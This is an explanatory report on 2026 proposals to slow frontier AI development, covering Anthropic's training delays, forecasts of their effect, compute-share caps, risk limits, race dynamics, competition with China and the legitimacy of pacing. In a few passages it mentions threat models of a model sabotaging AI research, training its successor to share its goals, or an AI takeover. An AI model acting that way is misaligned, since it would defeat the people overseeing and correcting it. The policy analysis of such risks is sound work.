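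*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two smaller steps that Anthropic took on its own. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

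### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also supplied the 75% risk in Gan's scenario, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland's estimate and Amodei's account of what Anthropic would give up could both be right, since a company that slows down alone may lose much of its lead while delaying dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

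Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every generation. Lifland estimates that if companies waited 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates, would delay it by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

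The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. He expects that a government agency could lengthen the wait, but it would probably have to lengthen it a lot to gain a year.

### Four ways to slow down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people support pacing without agreeing on what it means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' letter, offers four specific meanings. Its numbers are examples, and it describes its proposals as tentative.

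| Option | Example | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on stronger models | All computing power serves customers | Companies could prepare training data to use afterwards |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Restrict which models may help with AI research | Only models trained at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise AI research |
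| Limit the risk each company may create | 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Nobody knows how to measure the risk reliably |

Under the second option, a company might label its ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would discourage this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would do all the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

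The third option is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It slows research and delays the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. It has the most effect if AI would otherwise improve itself very quickly, so people who doubt that will happen have less reason to object.

The fourth option would allow a very high level of risk. The AI Futures Project itself points out that US aviation rules permit only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The option's limit of 1% a month per company is meant to fit a total risk of 40% with three companies, but that works only if the dangerous period lasts about 17 months. If slowing down stretched it to 30 months, three companies at the limit would create a total risk of 59%.

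In August, the AI Futures Project considered a risk limit the best option in the long run. By November, Westover (2026) was arguing against relying on one yet, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* on the group's blog. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to make subjective judgements under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover adds that a driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge is close, even if they know exactly where it is. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had built anything that an auditor would stop.

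In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) favour a version of the second option. Companies would log every job on their chips, and independent auditors would check what share of computing power went into making models more capable. Capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Larsen and Dean think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to arrange something more lasting.

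### Can a regulator promise both safety and a short delay?

A limit on risk can force a company to wait until its next model is safe enough, however long that takes. A government that fears foreign rivals will also want a limit on the delay. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both limits. In Gan's example, the combined hazard rate of three companies may never exceed 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each, and AI must reach each level of ability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

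The scenario is the one from the earlier sections, with 18 months of development and a 75% risk at full speed. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that half of it goes into improving models and 5% into safety. A month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. The 18 months, the 75% and the year that a rival would need to catch up are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, and Gan derived the 8.3% from the project's judgement that regulation could reduce the risk to 40%.

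Without any safety research, the danger from merely having the final model would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. The 57% threshold mentioned earlier is 17.2 divided by 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months of doing nothing else would be too little.

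A company with enough time for safety research may still be unable to develop the model. Gan's safety-first plan avoids this problem because computing power quadruples in the first 12 months. The company can then repeat the original development schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and put the rest into more safety research.

| Lowest productivity of safety research the regulator must allow for | Can it promise both? | Services customers lose over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
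|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the scenario's figure | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, after 12 months of safety research | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes, after 7.5 months of safety research | 4.1% | 8% |

The 13% loss over five years makes the plan sound easier than it would be. The loss is that small only because growing computing power makes the later years so much more valuable. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without customers, so somebody would have to pay the companies.

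The monthly limit also guarantees less safety than the 8% figure suggests. If the three companies together stayed exactly at their combined limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The chance is lower under Gan's plan because the hazard stays well below the limit for most of that time.

The plan depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, safety research would have to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Amodei's claim that today's models are very informative is a reason for optimism, but a regulator would still need to know how much a month of research reduces the risk. Until someone measures that, a regulator can fix either the dates or the risk, but the other will be uncertain. Under one way of enforcing Gan's limit, the delay would grow from 12 months to 25 if safety research were half as productive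 as expected.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would destroy the prize and cost each of them another 100. If both slow down, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If both race, their chances are still even but the risk is 20%. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning and the risk is 15%. The table shows the first company's expected payoff in each case.

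| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 42.5 | −6.5 |
| Company races | 61.5 | 20 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 20 when they could have had 42.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 26.5 for racing would solve it, but an announcement that everyone should slow down wouldn't, because each company would still gain by breaking its word.

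Now suppose each company would lose 400 in a catastrophe. A company then does better by slowing down if its rival also slows down (27.5, against 16.5 for racing), but it still does better by racing if its rival races. These companies need good evidence about each other more than they need a penalty, and embedded evaluators could supply it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed the July letter partly because he thought it would help show that others also see a possible need to coordinate.

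But more information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can each move faster by skimping on safety. They find that the danger can increase when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking less care might put it ahead. Auditors may therefore do better to reveal whether a company is keeping to an agreement than how good its unreleased models are. Larsen and Dean's disclosures would mostly reveal compliance, because they cover how a company uses its chips.

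### Would China simply overtake?

Even if American companies all slowed down together, Chinese ones might not. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, and after a stop they would have nothing new to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses these figures to model a country six months behind, which at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

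A year is much less than the "many years" of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. But *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead in months is the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese lab's speed while devoting 29% as large a share of its computing power to research as the Chinese lab does.

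There are limits to how much slower the American lab could go. Under a 15% cap, it would have about half as much computing power for research as the Chinese lab had in total. If the Chinese lab put more than half of its computing power into research, it would catch up with the American lab and then pull ahead. China could also pool the computing power of several companies, or get more chips if American export controls failed.

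Slowing down might even protect America's lead over China. American companies can't yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so if they develop them as fast as possible, China could gain the same abilities almost immediately. Time spent on security would be more valuable than a few months of extra progress that could be stolen.

Gan's model gives a stronger reason to be cautious about acting alone. If the other country keeps racing, a risk limit or an age limit on research models can make the leading country's AI safer but raise the risk for the world. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, which lets the rival catch up when models are most dangerous. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. The best rule for a country that expects others to follow its example might therefore be a poor one if nobody does.

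### How a pause can backfire

Chips keep accumulating during a pause on research. The AI Futures Project compares the unused computing power to dry tinder, because it could cause very rapid progress once an agreement ended. The group's Plan A includes a five-year international pause. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold in that time. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so work would resume about 32 times as fast. An agreement could reduce this danger by limiting new data centres as well as research, but that would also hold back the use of existing AI.

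The same growth makes cheating more tempting. Gan supposes that two countries agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have many more chips. The other country would have less time to notice and respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, but if that cost doubles, the countries can't sustain an agreement at all.

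These dates show why inspectors who are good enough in the first year may not be by the third. They can't be used to predict how long a real agreement would last, because they depend on how much Gan assumes each country values winning.

A pause could also last too long, as Bostrom warned. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, have proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous AI research until the research can go ahead without risks such as human extinction. Nobody may ever be able to prove that it can. An expiry date would prevent an accidental permanent ban, but it would also let everyone have chips ready for that day. Letting research restart in small steps might be safer, because the decision would not depend entirely on a fixed date or on proof of safety.

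### What delay would cost

Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, also explains what people lose by waiting. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Bostrom's calculations for people now alive depend on the same kind of loss.

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, about 21 million people would die because of that delay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion, so the wait would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.26 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only one death in ten, a reduction of about 0.026 points would be enough.

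That threshold is easy to meet if safety research works at all, even without counting future generations. But a wait during which nobody did useful safety work would not meet it.

Slowing research also gives up fewer benefits than stopping the use of AI. Under most of the proposals, doctors, scientists and businesses could keep using existing models, and perhaps use them more as companies moved chips from research to serving customers. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not be slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. This is possible, but if careful development were always as fast as racing, companies would have little need of a law requiring it.

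### Too convenient, or too weak?

Some opponents suspect the companies want rules for their own benefit. Amodei acknowledges that calling for regulation has led people to accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford assessments and audits that might ruin a small competitor. Even a cap on research computing power could protect the leaders. If every company may use 15% of its chips for research, one with ten times as many chips keeps a tenfold advantage.

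Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking a comfortable arrangement with Washington would normally oppose both. The rules could also apply only to the most powerful models, which would spare small companies most of the cost.

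The more serious danger, which Westover describes, is that assessors give in to pressure and approve models they should have stopped. This is a better argument for simple rules than for having none, because a government would find it much harder to punish or favour particular companies through a uniform limit on computing power than through an assessor's judgement.

Other critics think the plan hardly slows anything. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that the driver should stop the car. Even if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, six waits of 14 days add up to only 12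 weeks.

Lifland also wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

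Much of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks good decisions can make the risks very small, and if he is right, a year or two of extra work would help a lot. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to make superintelligence safe. Neither has evidence that should persuade the other, and this uncertainty favours Lifland's greater caution, since a company that finds out it was wrong may not get another chance. Even so, a pause might not work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint, though he adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

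### Who may set the pace for everyone?

At present, each company decides how fast to develop AI, and its decision affects people who have no say in it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or company. Amodei also wants society to have a say. He notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, so companies may need that help to slow down together.

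Surveys suggest that the American public would accept a slower pace. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Of these adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question framed slower development as a trade-off for safety, without mentioning medical advances or competition with China. It also covered data security, so the answers are weak evidence of how people view the risk of extinction.

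AI researchers were more divided when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents picked the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Under that assumption no project would fall behind its rivals, so the researchers who wanted faster progress had other reasons for wanting it.

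Both surveys predate the events that changed Amodei's mind. Someone who was happy with the speed of AI development in 2023 might think the 2026 speed far too high.

American opinion could justify an American law, but the risks and benefits would reach everyone. Even an agreement between the United States and China would represent countries with only about a fifth of the world's people, and China's citizens could not vote on it. Häggström demands informed consent from a solid majority of humanity before anyone launches superintelligence. The agreement would fall well short of that, but a pause needs less consent than a launch because it keeps the decision open, while a launch can't be undone. This difference shrinks the longer a pause lasts, because the pause is also irreversible for people who die waiting.
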